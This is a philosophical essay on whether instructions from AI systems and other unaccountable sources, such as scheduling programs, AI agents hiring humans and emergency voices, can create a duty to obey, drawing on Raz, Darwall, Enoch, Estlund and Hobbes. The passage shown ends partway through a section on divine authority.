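# How people should respond to instructions from AI systems and other actors that cannot be held to account

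## What counts as an instruction, and who can answer for it

An instruction is a message that tells someone to do something, not merely to consider it. Until recently, nearly every instruction came from a person, or from an institution in which some person had written it and could explain it. Traffic lights are an old exception, though a road authority is responsible for each one. Now a scheduling program can move a nurse to the night shift, a tax office's computer can send a demand for repayment, and an AI manager, meaning a system that assigns, supervises or evaluates employees' work, may run the staff of a shop. A court cannot jail such software, the software owns nothing with which to compensate anyone, and the person who gets the message often cannot find out who is responsible for it. Philosophers have long argued about when one person's instruction obliges another to act, and lawyers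 have worked out rules for soldiers, employees and officials who receive bad orders, but most of that thinking assumes a speaker who can answer for what he says. How much of it applies to a speaker who cannot is an open question that now matters in practice.

### Instructions and their neighbours

Suppose someone in a warehouse says to a porter, "Move the boxes out of the corridor." If the speaker is the porter's shift supervisor, this is an instruction, and the porter owes an explanation if he doesn't move them.

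If a colleague tells the porter to move the boxes because he is likely to trip in the dark, that is advice. The reason for moving them existed before the colleague spoke, and the porter wrongs nobody by ignoring him. Hobbes drew a similar distinction in *Leviathan*. The person who commands says "Do this" "without expecting other reason than the will of him that says it", while the person who counsels argues from the hearer's benefit. Hobbes inferred that a command aims at the speaker's own good, which seems wrong, since the supervisor may be clearing a fire exit for the porter's sake. We can still tell commands from advice by where the reason comes from, without accepting that inference.

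If someone from the office next door, who has no say over the porter's work, asks the porter for a favour, that is a request, and making it seems to change what the porter has reason to do. Enoch (2011), in *Giving Practical Reasons*, gives the example of asking someone to read a mediocre draft on a topic that does not interest them. They had no reason to read it before being asked, but they have one afterwards. Enoch calls this robust reason-giving, and distinguishes it from pointing out a reason that already existed and from changing the facts so that an existing reason starts to apply. He explains it partly by the asker's intentions, so it is not obvious that a scheduling program can give reasons in this way.

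Lewis (2018), in *The Discretionary Normativity of Requests*, classifies what people say by whether the speaker creates a reason by speaking and whether that reason obliges the hearer. A command creates an obligation, while a demand, in his usage, presses one the hearer already had. A request creates a reason that the hearer may decline to act on. Someone who only reports a fact ("the inspector is due at noon") neither creates a reason nor obliges anyone. Polite wording is a poor guide to these differences. In Lewis's example, a bus mechanic, Bronwen, says to her apprentice, "Please would you change the oils", and an apprentice who took this for a favour she could decline would have misunderstood her job. When Bronwen repeats the words some hours later, she is making a demand, because the apprentice is already obliged to do the work. Courteous wording is also a poor guide in software, because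 designers usually use it whatever happens to people who ignore the message.

Offers, threats and warnings also resemble instructions, but they work through consequences. "Move the boxes and I'll give you twenty pounds" is a paid offer: the porter already had a reason to want money, and the speaker has made moving the boxes a way to get it. "Move the boxes or I'll cut your hours" is a threat. The usual test for telling an offer from a threat is whether the speaker proposes to leave the hearer better or worse off than some baseline, but people can disagree about the baseline. If the supervisor says "no overtime unless you move them", the answer depends on whether the porter was already due the overtime. "Move the boxes or the fire inspector will fine you" is a warning, because the speaker has no control over the fine. Anderson, in *On the Immorality of Threatening*, argues that this control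 matters morally, and that someone who bluffs with a credible threat is likely to do a greater and different wrong than someone who lies about a danger from another source.

Warnings and threats are hard to tell apart in automated messages. Suppose the porter's phone shows "Boxes still in corridor. Your Thursday shift may be cancelled." The message is worded as a forecast, but it is a threat if the program that sent it also cancels the shifts. The porter may have no way of knowing whether it does.

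### Practical, de facto and epistemic authority

Practical authority is the power to give someone a duty to act by telling them to act. The supervisor has some authority over the porter, so once she tells him to move the boxes, he ought to move them even if he would rather sweep the loading bay first. Most theorists hold that such a duty is content-independent, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004) explains. The duty comes from who gave the instruction, not from its merits, so she could equally have given him a duty to stack the boxes by the door. Joseph Raz, whose account is the most influential, adds that an authoritative instruction is pre-emptive, meaning that it replaces some of the hearer's own reasons instead of being weighed alongside them. How many reasons it replaces depends on the scope of the authority. A manager's instruction can exclude the consideration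 that another task would be more efficient without excluding the consideration that the task is dangerous or immoral, because her authority doesn't extend that far.

An actor has de facto authority when people obey it, whether or not it has a right to be obeyed. A caller who imitates a supervisor's voice has this authority for as long as the trick works. In its discussion of states, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy ties de facto authority to a belief among many subjects that the state really has authority. People who follow software may not hold that belief. They follow a routing app out of habit, or because the screen has no other button.

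A source has epistemic authority when its statements are good evidence of what is true or best, as a doctor's diagnosis is. A program that models evacuation routes may be a better guide than anyone in the warehouse to whether the boxes are a danger. A porter who ignores its output may be acting foolishly, but he has disobeyed nobody unless someone with practical authority told him to follow the program. The fact that the program is usually right does not by itself oblige him to follow it.

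### Three parts of accountability

Accountability means that others can demand reasons, impose sanctions and seek redress. Suppose the porter moves the boxes, hurts his back, and then learns that they held vaccines, which have spoiled in the heat outside. He can ask the supervisor for her reasons, the company can discipline her, and it can pay for the vaccines and his lost wages. These are three separate things, which is easy to miss because they come together in an ordinary workplace.

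Explaining an instruction and facing consequences for it do not always go together. The law firm Morgan Lewis, in *AI Concierge Services* (2026), points out that a liability cap in a travel company's terms may limit what it has to pay but leave open who must answer the phone when its booking bot sends a traveller to the wrong airport. The traveller may then be compensated without getting an answer. A chatbot, by contrast, can produce a fluent explanation at any hour, but nobody can discipline it and it has no money to pay compensation. Its explanation also may not describe the process that produced the instruction.

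An unaccountable non-human actor is a non-human source of instructions that cannot itself answer for them, bear a sanction or repair any harm they cause. A source still fits this definition if a person behind it can do all three.

How easily people can reach that person depends on their relationship to the AI system. In *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, a review of research on AI agents, Zhu and Cai (2026) distinguish the person who delegates a task to an agent, the operator who supervises it, and the people its actions affect, who may have neither delegated nor operated anything. They conclude that the affected people need their own channels for notice, contestation and remedy. A programmer can switch off a coding assistant that tells her to restart a server, but the porter did not set up the system that messages him and probably doesn't have the password for it.

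### How agents already direct people

An autonomous agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps and chooses its own means, including messages to people. Its principal is the person or organisation it acts for. Such agents often make requests of people, mostly their own users. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), the AI developer Anthropic classified the reasons its programming agent, Claude Code, stopped work in a sample of 500,000 completed turns. In 35% of cases the agent stopped to offer the user a choice between approaches, in 21% to gather diagnostic information or test results, in 12% to request missing credentials or access, and in 11% to get approval before acting. The figures cover one product, and Anthropic had Claude do the classifying, so they are more useful as a guide to the range of requests than to the exact share of each.

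In most of these exchanges, the person still has authority over the machine. When an agent asks for approval, its user can refuse. The Model Context Protocol is an open standard for connecting AI applications to outside tools and data. When a server requests input from the user, the protocol requires the application to show which server is asking and give clear options to decline or cancel. This tells the user which software is making the request, but not which person, if any, wants the information.

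Agents can also hire strangers through RentAHuman, a marketplace that opened in February 2026. JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026) lists errands on the site, such as checking that a shop's address exists or watering a tree that looks dry. Such a listing is a paid offer that anyone may ignore, but once a worker accepts it, the details of where to go and what to photograph function as instructions.

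Zhu and Cai reviewed research papers and technical specifications available up to 31 August 2026 and found no general protocol by which AI agents could recruit, pay, prioritise and verify human work across institutions. They describe what exists as a pattern of escalation, in which an agent passes a person whatever it cannot do or decide. This may be a missing fact, an irreversible step, a conflict between policies, a physical task, or sometimes a judgment that somebody has to take responsibility for. Their review was selective, not exhaustive, so they may have missed something.

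*A2H* (2026) proposes a standardised digital identity for each person, the Human Card, which would let an agent look up someone's availability and expertise the way it calls a software tool. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), from Google DeepMind, offers a broader framework that includes AI systems delegating to humans and treats the transfer of responsibility and accountability as part of delegation. Neither is yet a standard that a porter could cite when a message arrives.

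### Four kinds of source

Instructions from different sources lack different parts of accountability. The table separates software that relays an order, an agent acting for a known principal, an agent whose principal is unknown or absent, and non-human sources other than AI. The last group has three rows because its members have little else in common.

| Source of the instruction | Who can give reasons | Who can bear a sanction | Who can repair the harm |
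|---|---|---|---|
| Software relaying a known person's order | That person | That person | That person or the employer |
| Agent that chose the instruction for a known principal | The principal, for the goal but perhaps not for the instruction | The principal, for how it set up and supervised the agent | The principal |
| Agent whose principal is unknown or absent | Nobody within reach | Nobody within reach | Nobody within reach |
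| Bureaucratic system | Often nobody: each official cites the rule | Rarely any one official | The institution |
| Decentralised organisation run by code | Nobody in particular | Nobody in particular | The common fund, if the code or a vote releases it |
| Deity | Only human interpreters | Only human interpreters | Only human interpreters |

When an app shows "Move the boxes out of the corridor" with the supervisor's name, and she did write the message, the app is only displaying her instruction, as a noticeboard would, and she can answer for it.

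The case is different if the supervisor told an agent to "get the building ready for the fire inspection" and the agent chose the boxes, the corridor and this porter. Agents interpret vague natural-language instructions, and *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) notes that this gives them greater discretion over how they carry out the task. The supervisor can explain why there is an inspection, but she may not know why a man with a bad back was given the heavy lifting. So reason-giving is lost first, at least for the particular instruction. Sanction and repair remain, since she or her company can still be disciplined or made to pay, but she would be sanctioned for careless delegation rather than for a choice she never made. A human go-between could answer for some of this, because the law makes a human agent liable for acts beyond what the principal expressly or impliedly authorised (*AI Agents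 and the Law*, 2025), but software cannot bear that liability.

When the principal is unknown, all three parts are out of reach, and there is some evidence of how common this problem is on the marketplace for errands. Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, collected 303 listings in February 2026. Ninety-nine had arrived through software channels rather than the website, yet the platform's requester-type field read "human" on 300 of the 303, including all ninety-nine. A person with a script could have posted some of those, so ninety-nine is not a count of autonomous agents. The numbers support the narrower finding that workers had no reliable way to tell a human requester from an agent. Labels had become more varied by 31 May, when YeckehZaare (2026), in *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings*, examined 779 task listings, of which 676 carried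 a human label, 72 an agent or bot label, and 31 the label "other". But the labels come from users or the platforms, and YeckehZaare cautions that they cannot show who designed a task, supervised it or benefited from it, so even an accurate "agent" label would not tell the worker who the principal was.

An absent principal has died, dissolved the company or simply forgotten that the agent is running. But a court or a payment company may later trace an unknown principal, which would make sanction and repair possible again. A principal can also be lost along a chain of requests. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) raises the worry that robots and other devices might pass requests among themselves until their work serves purposes that nobody authorised. Every device could then correctly identify the one that asked it, and the trail would still not end at a person who wanted the result.

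People were given instructions that nobody could answer for long before AI. An official who says "the system won't let me" is passing on an instruction that nobody present chose and perhaps nobody present understands. Someone harmed by a bureaucracy can usually still seek compensation, because the institution has a budget and a legal address. In 1986 the legal theorist Meir Dan-Cohen imagined an extreme case, which JURIST retells, in which a company replaces its workers with machines, hands its decisions to computers and buys back its own shares until it has no owners. He argued that corporate law did not prevent this and that outsiders would hardly notice. Such a company could presumably still pay damages, though nobody inside it could explain a decision or feel a penalty. A decentralised organisation run by code comes close to this in practice. Its rules execute automatically, its members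 may be scattered and anonymous, and whether an injured porter gets anything from the common fund depends on what the code allows or how the members vote.

A deity differs from the other actors because believers commonly hold that God's commands bind them and that God owes them no explanation, let alone compensation. If they are right, practical authority can exist without accountability to the person who obeys, so nobody can assume without argument that an unaccountable source lacks authority. People can still hold to account the prophet or priest who reports a command, which helps somewhat because many divine instructions reach people that way.

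A porter who reads "Move the boxes out of the corridor" on a screen therefore needs to know whether he must obey, whether he may refuse, and whom to ask. Whether he must obey depends on whether anyone with practical authority is behind the message. Whether he may refuse is a separate matter, because he might have no duty to comply and still lose his shift for refusing, or have a general duty to obey his supervisor and still be entitled to refuse a load that will injure him. Whom to ask depends on who is accountable for the message, and this can be the most pressing question, since a minute with the right person might settle the other two. If the message came from an agent with no traceable principal, he has to answer those two without that help.

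## Whether an instruction from a machine can create a duty to obey

When a supervisor writes the message on the porter's screen, any duty to obey it comes from her authority. An instruction that a program generates on its own is a harder case. On the analysis spelled out in *Occam's Razor and Non-Voluntarist Accounts of Political Authority* (Maring, 2022), the program has authority only if its instruction itself grounds the duty, though stronger considerations may outweigh that duty. If the warehouse is on fire, the porter ought to help clear the corridor whatever his screen shows. So he can have a duty to do what a program tells him without the program having authority over him.

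### The service conception

A duty to obey a machine is most plausible under Joseph Raz's theory, because it makes authority depend mostly on what an authority does for the people under it. Raz set out this theory, which he called the service conception, in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986). *Legitimate Political Authority and Expertise* (Peter, 2019) explains that a legitimate authority on this view serves those subject to it and not its own purposes.

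According to the dependence thesis, an authority should base its decisions on reasons that already apply to the people it instructs. An arbitrator in a pay dispute, for example, should consider what the two sides owe each other, not which ruling would win her more work. These reasons don't have to be selfish. A parent's reasons include the child's welfare, and a porter's include the safety of whoever receives the goods.

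The normal justification thesis is an account of what gives an authority the right to be obeyed. On this account, the usual way to show that Ann has authority over Ben is to show that he would probably comply better with the reasons he already has if he treated her instructions as binding than if he worked out for himself what those reasons require.

The pre-emption thesis is the claim that an authoritative instruction replaces some of the hearer's own reasons, as in the example of the supervisor and her porter. The arbitrator has already weighed the arguments about pay. If the parties weigh them again alongside her ruling, they count the same arguments twice and lose the benefit of having asked her.

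Twenty years later, Raz revised and defended the account in *The Problem of Authority*. This version includes an independence condition, which limits authority to matters where it is better to get the answer right than to decide for oneself. A matchmaking program might pick a better wife for the porter than he would, but it would have no authority over whom he marries.

Raz's theory isn't limited to governments. *Theories of Normative Legitimacy Beyond the State* (2025) uses it to work out how to judge non-state regulators. It is less clear whether the theory also extends to things that are not people, because Raz was writing about people and their institutions.

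### A program that sorts vaccines

Suppose the porter's warehouse receives pallets of vaccine, and he has to put each one in the freezer or the refrigerator. Freezing ruins some vaccines, while others spoil unless they stay frozen, and the labels are often incomplete. A program with access to the manufacturers' records shows him "Freezer" or "Refrigerator" for each pallet. Out of every 100 pallets, he would get 80 right on his own and the program gets 95 right, and their mistakes are independent.

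On these figures, the porter and the program disagree on 23 of every 100 pallets. The program is right on 19 of those and the porter on 4. If he always follows the program, he gets 95 right, and if he goes by his own view whenever they disagree, he gets 80. Suppose he overrides the program only when he feels sure, which happens on 10 of the 23, and he is right on 3 of those 10. Then he gets 91 right, which is better than judging every pallet himself but worse than always following the program. Overriding would help only if he were right more than half the time when he did it.

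This is why Raz thought that a person should sometimes set his own assessment aside rather than just give it less weight. He left open an exception for clear mistakes, which he distinguished from large ones. Someone checking a long sum of whole numbers and one decimal fraction can see at a glance that a whole-number answer is wrong, even if only slightly, but he might have to redo the sum to discover that another answer is out by thousands. In the warehouse, if the freezer door is hanging open and the thermometer reads 20°C, the porter can tell that "Freezer" is a mistake without redoing the program's work.

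The argument that the program has authority over him then runs as follows:

1. A source has authority over someone on a matter if he would comply better with the reasons he already has by treating its instructions as binding, provided that the instructions reflect those reasons and that getting the matter right is more important than deciding it himself.
2. The porter already has reasons to keep the vaccines usable, because patients need them and he took a job that includes looking after them.
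3. The program's instructions reflect those reasons, since they depend on what each vaccine needs.
4. He would comply better by treating the instructions as binding than by judging each pallet himself.
5. It is more important that the vaccines stay usable than that he chooses where to put them.
6. So the program has authority over him about where the pallets go.

The third premise can fail for reasons other than inaccuracy. If the company that makes the freezer had tuned the program to keep the freezer full, its instructions would reflect the company's interests even when they happened to be right. It is also unclear whether a program can respond to reasons at all. Peter argues that a legitimate authority must be able to identify the relevant reasons, or be ready to defer to someone who can, and that giving the right instructions by luck is not enough. The vaccine program doesn't rely on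 luck, since its score comes from the records and would hold up on new pallets. It meets Peter's condition if that requires only a reliable ability, but probably not if it requires understanding why spoiled vaccine is bad.

The porter must also be able to find out whether the fourth premise is true. Placani (2021) describes people's ability to know who their authorities are as a crucial requirement of Raz's account, and doubts whether it is feasible. It looks feasible for the vaccine program, because someone can count spoiled pallets. *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (2022) makes a similar point about medicine, where researchers can test a machine's guidance in randomised trials. It also warns that such checks, along with trust and shared interests, are often missing where organisations use computers to exercise power. Workers whose shifts are set by software,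 for example, have no randomised trial of the scheduler run on their behalf.

Still, a machine could satisfy premises 2 to 5 in at least some existing settings. Most of the disagreement is about the first premise.

### Better results and the right to demand

Stephen Darwall accepts that authoritative instructions pre-empt other reasons but denies that better compliance can explain how anyone gets the power to issue them. In his example, as Peter describes it, a financial expert tells a client how to provide for retirement. The client might do best by treating her directions as if they were orders, but she still can't order him to save. If he ignores her, he is being foolish with his own money, but he isn't disobeying her.

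In *Authority, Accountability, and Preemption*, Darwall calls the benefits of following such an expert "reasons of the wrong kind" for authority. If someone offers a man a thousand pounds to believe that the earth is flat, he has a reason to want the belief but no evidence that it is true. Similarly, the benefits give the client a reason to treat the expert as an authority, but they don't show that she is one.

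According to Darwall, the expert lacks the standing to make demands. The review of *The Second-Person Standpoint* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews discusses his case of a sergeant who orders a private to do push-ups. If the order is valid and the private ignores it, he in some sense wrongs the sergeant, rather than merely making a mistake about what is good for him. Darwall holds that the standing to make demands comes from relationships in which people can hold each other accountable. If the porter puts a pallet in the refrigerator against the program's instruction and the vaccine spoils, he may have wronged the patients and his employer, but it would be odd to say that he owes the program an apology.

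Raz conceded part of this in the reply that Peter quotes. He says the normal justification thesis is not met when the only reason to think an instruction correct is that it represents an expert view about what is good to do. Expertise counts towards practical authority only when combined with something else, such as a need for co-ordination or for someone to fix a vague boundary. Star and Delmas (2011) side with Raz on what they take to be Darwall's strongest criticism, and think the service conception survives it.

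This concession seems to leave the vaccine program with only epistemic authority. The program is a good source of evidence about where a pallet belongs, but the pallet would belong there even if the screen were blank.

But Raz's reply does not rule out authority for a machine that co-ordinates people. Suppose ten porters drive forklift trucks through narrow aisles, and a program assigns each of them a route. A porter assigned to aisle 4 had no reason to choose it over aisle 5 before the assignment, but now has a strong one, because the other nine are relying on everyone to keep to the assigned aisles. The instruction changes what the porter should do, just as a law about which side of the road to drive on changes what drivers should do. If co-ordination is what turns an expert into an authority, Raz's reply does not explain why the co-ordinator must be a person.

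Hershovitz (2011), in *The Role of Authority*, rejects this whole way of arguing. He says that being able to play the role of an authority does not by itself make anyone an authority. Suppose two rival programs could each route the trucks safely. Before the warehouse installs one of them, both have this ability, but the porters don't have to obey both. Raz could answer that only a program people actually follow can co-ordinate them, so only the installed one has authority. That is a fair answer up to a point, but the porters follow the installed program because a manager chose it and told them to, which suggests that any duty to obey it comes partly from the manager's authority.

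Stone and Mittelstadt (2024), in *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation*, raise the same problem for automated decisions generally. They think much of the research confuses legitimacy with accuracy, expertise, efficiency or fairness. Someone awaiting trial can ask why Magistrate Smith is entitled to decide on bail and Joe is not, and learning that Joe would decide more accurately doesn't answer the question. In *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*, Estlund imagines people with the one true religion claiming the right to rule everyone else. Even if they are the experts, others doubt it, and he thinks this doubt prevents their expertise from giving them authority. A porter who can see the error rates has less excuse for doubt than an unbeliever does, so Estlund's point is weaker against the vaccine program than against one meant to identify which employees deserve promotion.

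### Alarms, prices and commands

David Enoch's distinction between kinds of reason-giving suggests another way to explain the forklift case without giving the program any authority. *Reason-Giving and the Law* contrasts robust reason-giving with two other kinds: "epistemic", which points out a reason, and "triggering", which makes a reason relevant by changing the facts. Jotwell, an online journal that reviews legal scholarship, illustrates triggering with a price rise. A shopper with a limited budget now has reason to buy less of the product, though the shop hasn't told her to do anything. She always had reason to leave enough money for the rent, and the new price only makes that reason relevant to this purchase.

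The noise of a fire alarm is evidence of a fire, and if an employer has a rule that everyone leaves when the alarm sounds, the noise also triggers a duty under that rule. Nobody concludes that the alarm has authority over the staff. We can describe the programs in the warehouse in the same way. The word "Freezer" is evidence about a pallet, while a route assignment triggers every driver's existing duty not to cause a collision.

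Kokešová (2023) notes in *Robust Reason-Giving vs. Mere Triggering Reason-Giving* that Enoch counts commands, like requests and promises, as robust reason-giving, for which the giver's intention is crucial. The speaker intends to give the hearer a reason, intends the hearer to recognise this, and intends the reason to depend on that recognition. These intentions are not enough, since a stranger may have all of them and still have no right to give orders. Enoch also requires that the hearer already has some reason to do what this speaker says. He therefore regards robust reason-giving as a special form of triggering, in which the speaker's communicated intention triggers the reason.

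On this view, if a routing program has no such intentions, it cannot give commands, although the porter may have just as much reason to stay in aisle 4.

One might object that Enoch requires too much. A half-asleep clerk who signs two hundred parking orders in an afternoon never forms an intention about any particular street, yet drivers are still not allowed to park on those streets. Enoch could say that the intention came from the council that set up the scheme. That seems right to me for parking orders, but it applies to the warehouse too.

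The supervisor can intend the porters to have a duty to follow any route that appears on the screen, and can tell them so. In that case the supervisor creates the duty, and the objection shows only that the program does not.

### Whether a machine can perform the act of commanding

The last objection is that a machine can display an imperative sentence but can't command, because it lacks both the intentions and the standing that commanding requires. Saying the words of a command isn't enough to give one, just as a spectator who shouts "Offside!" doesn't stop the game. Himma's definition in *The Nature of Authority* requires authoritative tellings to come from personal beings.

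Rabanos and Spaić (2026), in *The Death of the Legal Author*, argue against the requirement of intention, at least for law. They observe that philosophers have mostly debated whether AI should create law, and much less whether it can. In their main example, a councillor in Porto Alegre, Brazil, revealed in November 2023 that ChatGPT had written an entire ordinance that the city's 35-member council had adopted. He had used a 49-word prompt and hidden the draft's origin because he thought it would otherwise never reach a vote. Rabanos and Spaić hold that ChatGPT has no intentions, and conclude that law can be created without intention.

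The example supports only the weaker claim that a machine's words can bind people once a body with authority adopts them. The Porto Alegre councillors did not write the ordinance, but they voted for it. Rabanos and Spaić themselves report Raz's view that a legal authority creates law by an act expressing the intention that a text should count as law, and the vote was such an act. A supervisor likewise makes a schedule binding when she approves it, even if she didn't draw it up.

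Their more general points are harder to answer. A council has no single mind, and we usually identify its intention by checking whether it followed the right procedure. Customary law developed gradually, without anyone issuing it. Both examples suggest that people can have a legal duty that no one person intended. But custom involves no command, so it shows that a duty can exist without a command and leaves open whether a command needs an intention.

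It is also unclear that every machine lacks intentions. One definition that Rabanos and Spaić mention treats intentions as practical attitudes that play a crucial role in plans. An autonomous agent comes close to having intentions in this sense if it has the goal of passing a fire inspection, works out that the corridor must be clear, and messages the porter to get it cleared. A definition that requires a conscious mental state would give a different result. Philosophers have long disagreed about what intention is, so the porter has to decide whether to move the boxes without a settled answer.

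Better planning doesn't give a machine the standing to issue orders. In law, as Rabanos and Spaić explain, a person or body has authority only because a rule of the legal system confers the power. A legislature could presumably pass a rule conferring such a power on a machine, but this would settle only the legal question, not whether anyone morally ought to obey the machine. On Darwall's account, moral standing belongs to persons who can make claims on one another, and whether an AI system could ever be among them is disputed. John Rawls requires citizens to have a capacity for a sense of justice, meaning that they can understand, apply and act from fair principles. *Artificial Persons* (2026) argues that a system without feelings could in principle understand and apply such principles. Even if that is right, it would only make the system one participant among many, because citizens' sense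 of justice doesn't give them authority over one another.

*Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation* (2025) considers AI systems in leadership roles and raises the possibility that authority requires a capacity for moral responsibility, which such systems arguably lack. The paper leaves the question open, but notes that some people may act as if an AI has legitimate authority over them either way. The AI would then have de facto authority over those people, even if philosophers showed that it lacked legitimate authority.

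### A voice in the cabin

An example in David Estlund's *Democratic Authority* (2008) involves all of these disputes. A flight attendant trying to help the injured after a plane crash tells a passenger, Joe, that she needs him to do as she says. Joe refuses. Estlund thinks Joe is still under her authority as if he had agreed, because it is wrong of him not to consent and this makes his refusal void. Estlund calls this normative consent. In *Normative Consent and Authority*, he contrasts it with the view that authority over a person requires their actual consent, and stresses that such authority is limited in scope and can be defeated. For example, the attendant can tell Joe to carry a stretcher but not to hand over his watch.

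Now suppose the attendants are unconscious, and an AI connected to the cabin's cameras and smoke sensors announces, "Row 14, leave by the rear left door." Much of the case stays the same. People will die if the aisles jam, everyone can hear the instruction, and most passengers will probably follow it. The AI may even have better information than an attendant, who can't see the smoke behind the rear galley. Joe would act badly if he pushed the other way because he dislikes taking orders from a machine.

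If Joe defies the attendant, he wrongs her as well as the injured, and she can reproach him on behalf of both, whereas if he defies the voice, he wrongs only the other passengers. Consent is also harder to apply to the voice. Joe can promise the attendant that he will help, and she can release him from the promise, but it is hard to say what a promise to the voice would amount to. He could promise the other passengers that he will follow the voice, and perhaps he would be wrong to refuse them that. If so, normative consent would give Joe a duty to the other passengers to follow the voice.

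Peter changes the example so that the flight attendant panics and yells random instructions that happen to get everyone out. She regards this as de facto authority that happens to work well, not legitimate authority. The mechanical equivalent would be a recording that plays "rear left door" after every crash, wherever the fire is. Passengers who follow it do well when the rear left door is the right one, but they have no good reason to trust it.

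It also matters who appointed the source. The airline chose and trained the attendant, and it could choose and test the AI voice. Suppose instead that the voice comes from a chatbot on a passenger's phone. It might be just as accurate, but the other passengers can't know that, and a second phone may be sending people to a different door. The airline didn't appoint an off-duty firefighter in row 9 either, but she can explain who she is and take charge in front of everyone. If she does and people start to follow her, most of us would say that Joe should too. A phone with the same following would have the same power to co-ordinate, so anyone who thinks co-ordination is enough for authority should say that Joe ought to follow the phone.

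Robert Paul Wolff would deny that Joe has a duty to obey any of them. In *In Defense of Anarchism* (1970), he argues that a responsible person must make the final decision about what to do, and that nobody can do this while accepting a duty to do something because someone else commanded it. As Coke (2018) puts the problem, morality would demand both self-rule and submission to the state's rule, which are incompatible. Maring quotes Wolff's example of a sinking ship whose captain orders people to man the lifeboats. Wolff allows that he had better do what the captain says, because disobeying would cause generally harmful confusion. But he would then be acting on his own judgment about the confusion, and the captain's order would matter only as a fact about what other people are likely to do.

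Wolff's view is awkward for armies and tax offices, but it fits the AI voice rather well. Joe can leave by the rear left door because the voice is probably right and because everyone else is going that way, and it isn't obvious what would be missing if he felt no duty to obey the voice as such. Wolff's view also doesn't require people to work everything out for themselves. The porter can look at the error rates, decide to follow the vaccine program without second-guessing it, and take responsibility for that policy. Raz would say that this is most of what he meant by accepting an authority, and that a person can use his judgment in choosing whom to follow. They still disagree about whether the porter is bound once he has chosen or may reconsider whenever he likes.

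But Wolff's argument applies to people as well as machines. If it is sound, the attendant and the warehouse supervisor have no authority either. Someone who believes that a supervisor can give the porter duties but a program can't needs a different argument, such as Darwall's or Enoch's.

### Authority of its own, delegated authority, or none

The case that a machine can have authority of its own is strongest where many people must act together quickly on information that only the machine has. The cabin voice fits this description, but the vaccine program doesn't. Even in the cabin, the conclusion depends on reading the service conception so that an authority need not be a person, and on rejecting the demand for standing. A rival explanation requires fewer assumptions. It holds that Joe has reason to follow the voice because everyone else is following it, whether or not it has authority.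 Suppose that a short circuit makes the floor lights flash towards the rear left door, and everyone goes that way. Joe now has good reason to go that way too, but nobody would say that the short circuit has authority over him. A defender of machine authority can answer that the voice, unlike the short circuit, would have named another door if the fire had been elsewhere. This makes the voice far more worth following, but it shows only that the voice is reliable, as an expert is, and Raz agreed that reliability is not enough for authority.

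Delegated authority explains most everyday cases. When a supervisor tells porters to take the route on their screens, she gives them a standing duty that each new message triggers, as a fire alarm triggers the duty to leave a building. The program doesn't need intentions or standing of its own, because the supervisor has both. A porter can therefore have a duty to follow an instruction that no human thought of. His supervisor didn't foresee that the screen would send him to aisle 4, but she did order him to take whichever aisle appeared. The duty is also limited by what the supervisor herself may order. She can't order him to lift a load that will injure him, so she can't give him a duty to lift it by having a program display the order.

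Stone and Mittelstadt show where this explanation is weaker. They accept that some powers, such as a company's lawful power to hire and fire, need no fresh justification when the company automates them. But automation often brings in new decision-makers. By designing COMPAS, a tool that scores the risk of releasing a defendant before trial, the company Northpointe gained influence over detention that had previously belonged to the state. A judge's authority does not automatically extend to a supplier's choices about what counts as risk. Similarly, if an outside firm set the expected driving pace in the forklift program, the porter may reasonably ask whether his supervisor ever chose that pace, or had the right to let the firm choose it.

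The remaining answer is that machines have no authority at all. Wolff denies authority to everyone, while followers of Darwall, Enoch or Himma can deny it to machines alone. The second group can accept nearly everything in the last two paragraphs, including that the porter must take aisle 4 and that Joe should leave by the rear left door. But they hold that the porter's duty comes from the supervisor's order and Joe's from the danger to other passengers. This view and the delegated one differ little in practice for programs that have a principal.

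The delegated answer seems the most defensible for now, because it fits ordinary judgments about the warehouse and doesn't require anyone to settle whether software has intentions. Some people will find it hard to accept that, on this view, an agent's instructions create no duty to obey if it has no principal or has gone beyond what its principal could lawfully order, however accurate it is. A person may still have excellent reasons to do what it says, and in an emergency may do wrong by ignoring it, but those reasons come from the situation and from what he owes to other people.

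## Whether authority requires someone who can be held to account

On the delegated view, an agent with no principal can't oblige anyone, because nobody with authority is behind it. Many people would give a simpler reason, which is that nobody can answer for what the agent tells them to do. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Whoever has a right to direct people must answer to those people for how he uses it.
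2. Some actors, including AI systems, cannot answer to anyone.
3. So those actors have no right to direct people.

Reason-giving, sanction and repair can each exist without the others, so the argument works only if machines lack whichever of them authority requires. It must also address rulers who supposedly have full authority but answer to nobody beneath them.

### A sovereign who answers to no subject

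In *Leviathan*, Hobbes's subjects agree with one another to set up a sovereign, who makes no agreement with them and so cannot break one. Each subject counts as having authorized whatever the sovereign does, so none of them can accuse him of injustice. Hobbes adds that if a judge could punish the sovereign, that judge would be the real sovereign and would need a judge above him, and so on without end.

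Yet in chapter 21 of *Leviathan*, Hobbes leaves subjects considerable liberty to refuse. A man may disobey an order to kill or wound himself, or to go without food or medicine. If the sovereign orders him to fight, he may often refuse without injustice, for instance if he sends a capable substitute, although the sovereign has the right to execute him for refusing. Subjects may not refuse when doing so would defeat the purpose for which people set up the sovereign. Their duty to obey ends when the sovereign can no longer protect them.

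Hobbes describes authority without accountability to the people under it, but he lets them refuse where obedience would harm them most. Someone who accepted a scheduling program's authority on Hobbes's terms could still refuse a load that would injure him. Accountability also doesn't require an endless series of judges, or anyone at the top, because courts can overrule ministers, parliaments can change the law that courts apply, and voters can dismiss parliaments.

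Juries pose a more familiar problem for the first premise. An English jury gives no reasons for its verdict, and since Bushell's Case in 1670 judges have been unable to punish jurors for reaching the wrong one. Jurors who convict an innocent man owe him no compensation, but he still has to go to prison. This is tolerable because other people answer for the trial. The judge must direct the jury properly, and an appeal court can quash the conviction.

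The premise is more plausible if it requires only that somebody, not necessarily the speaker, answers for an instruction. But then the argument shows at most that a machine's instructions don't bind people when nobody answers for them, not that they never bind people.

### Abraham and the voice

God is the other traditional example of a ruler who answers to nobody. Yet in Genesis 18 Abraham asks whether the judge of all the earth will do what is right, and bargains with God over how many good people would be enough to save Sodom. Abraham can ask God for reasons, but he could hardly impose a sanction on him.

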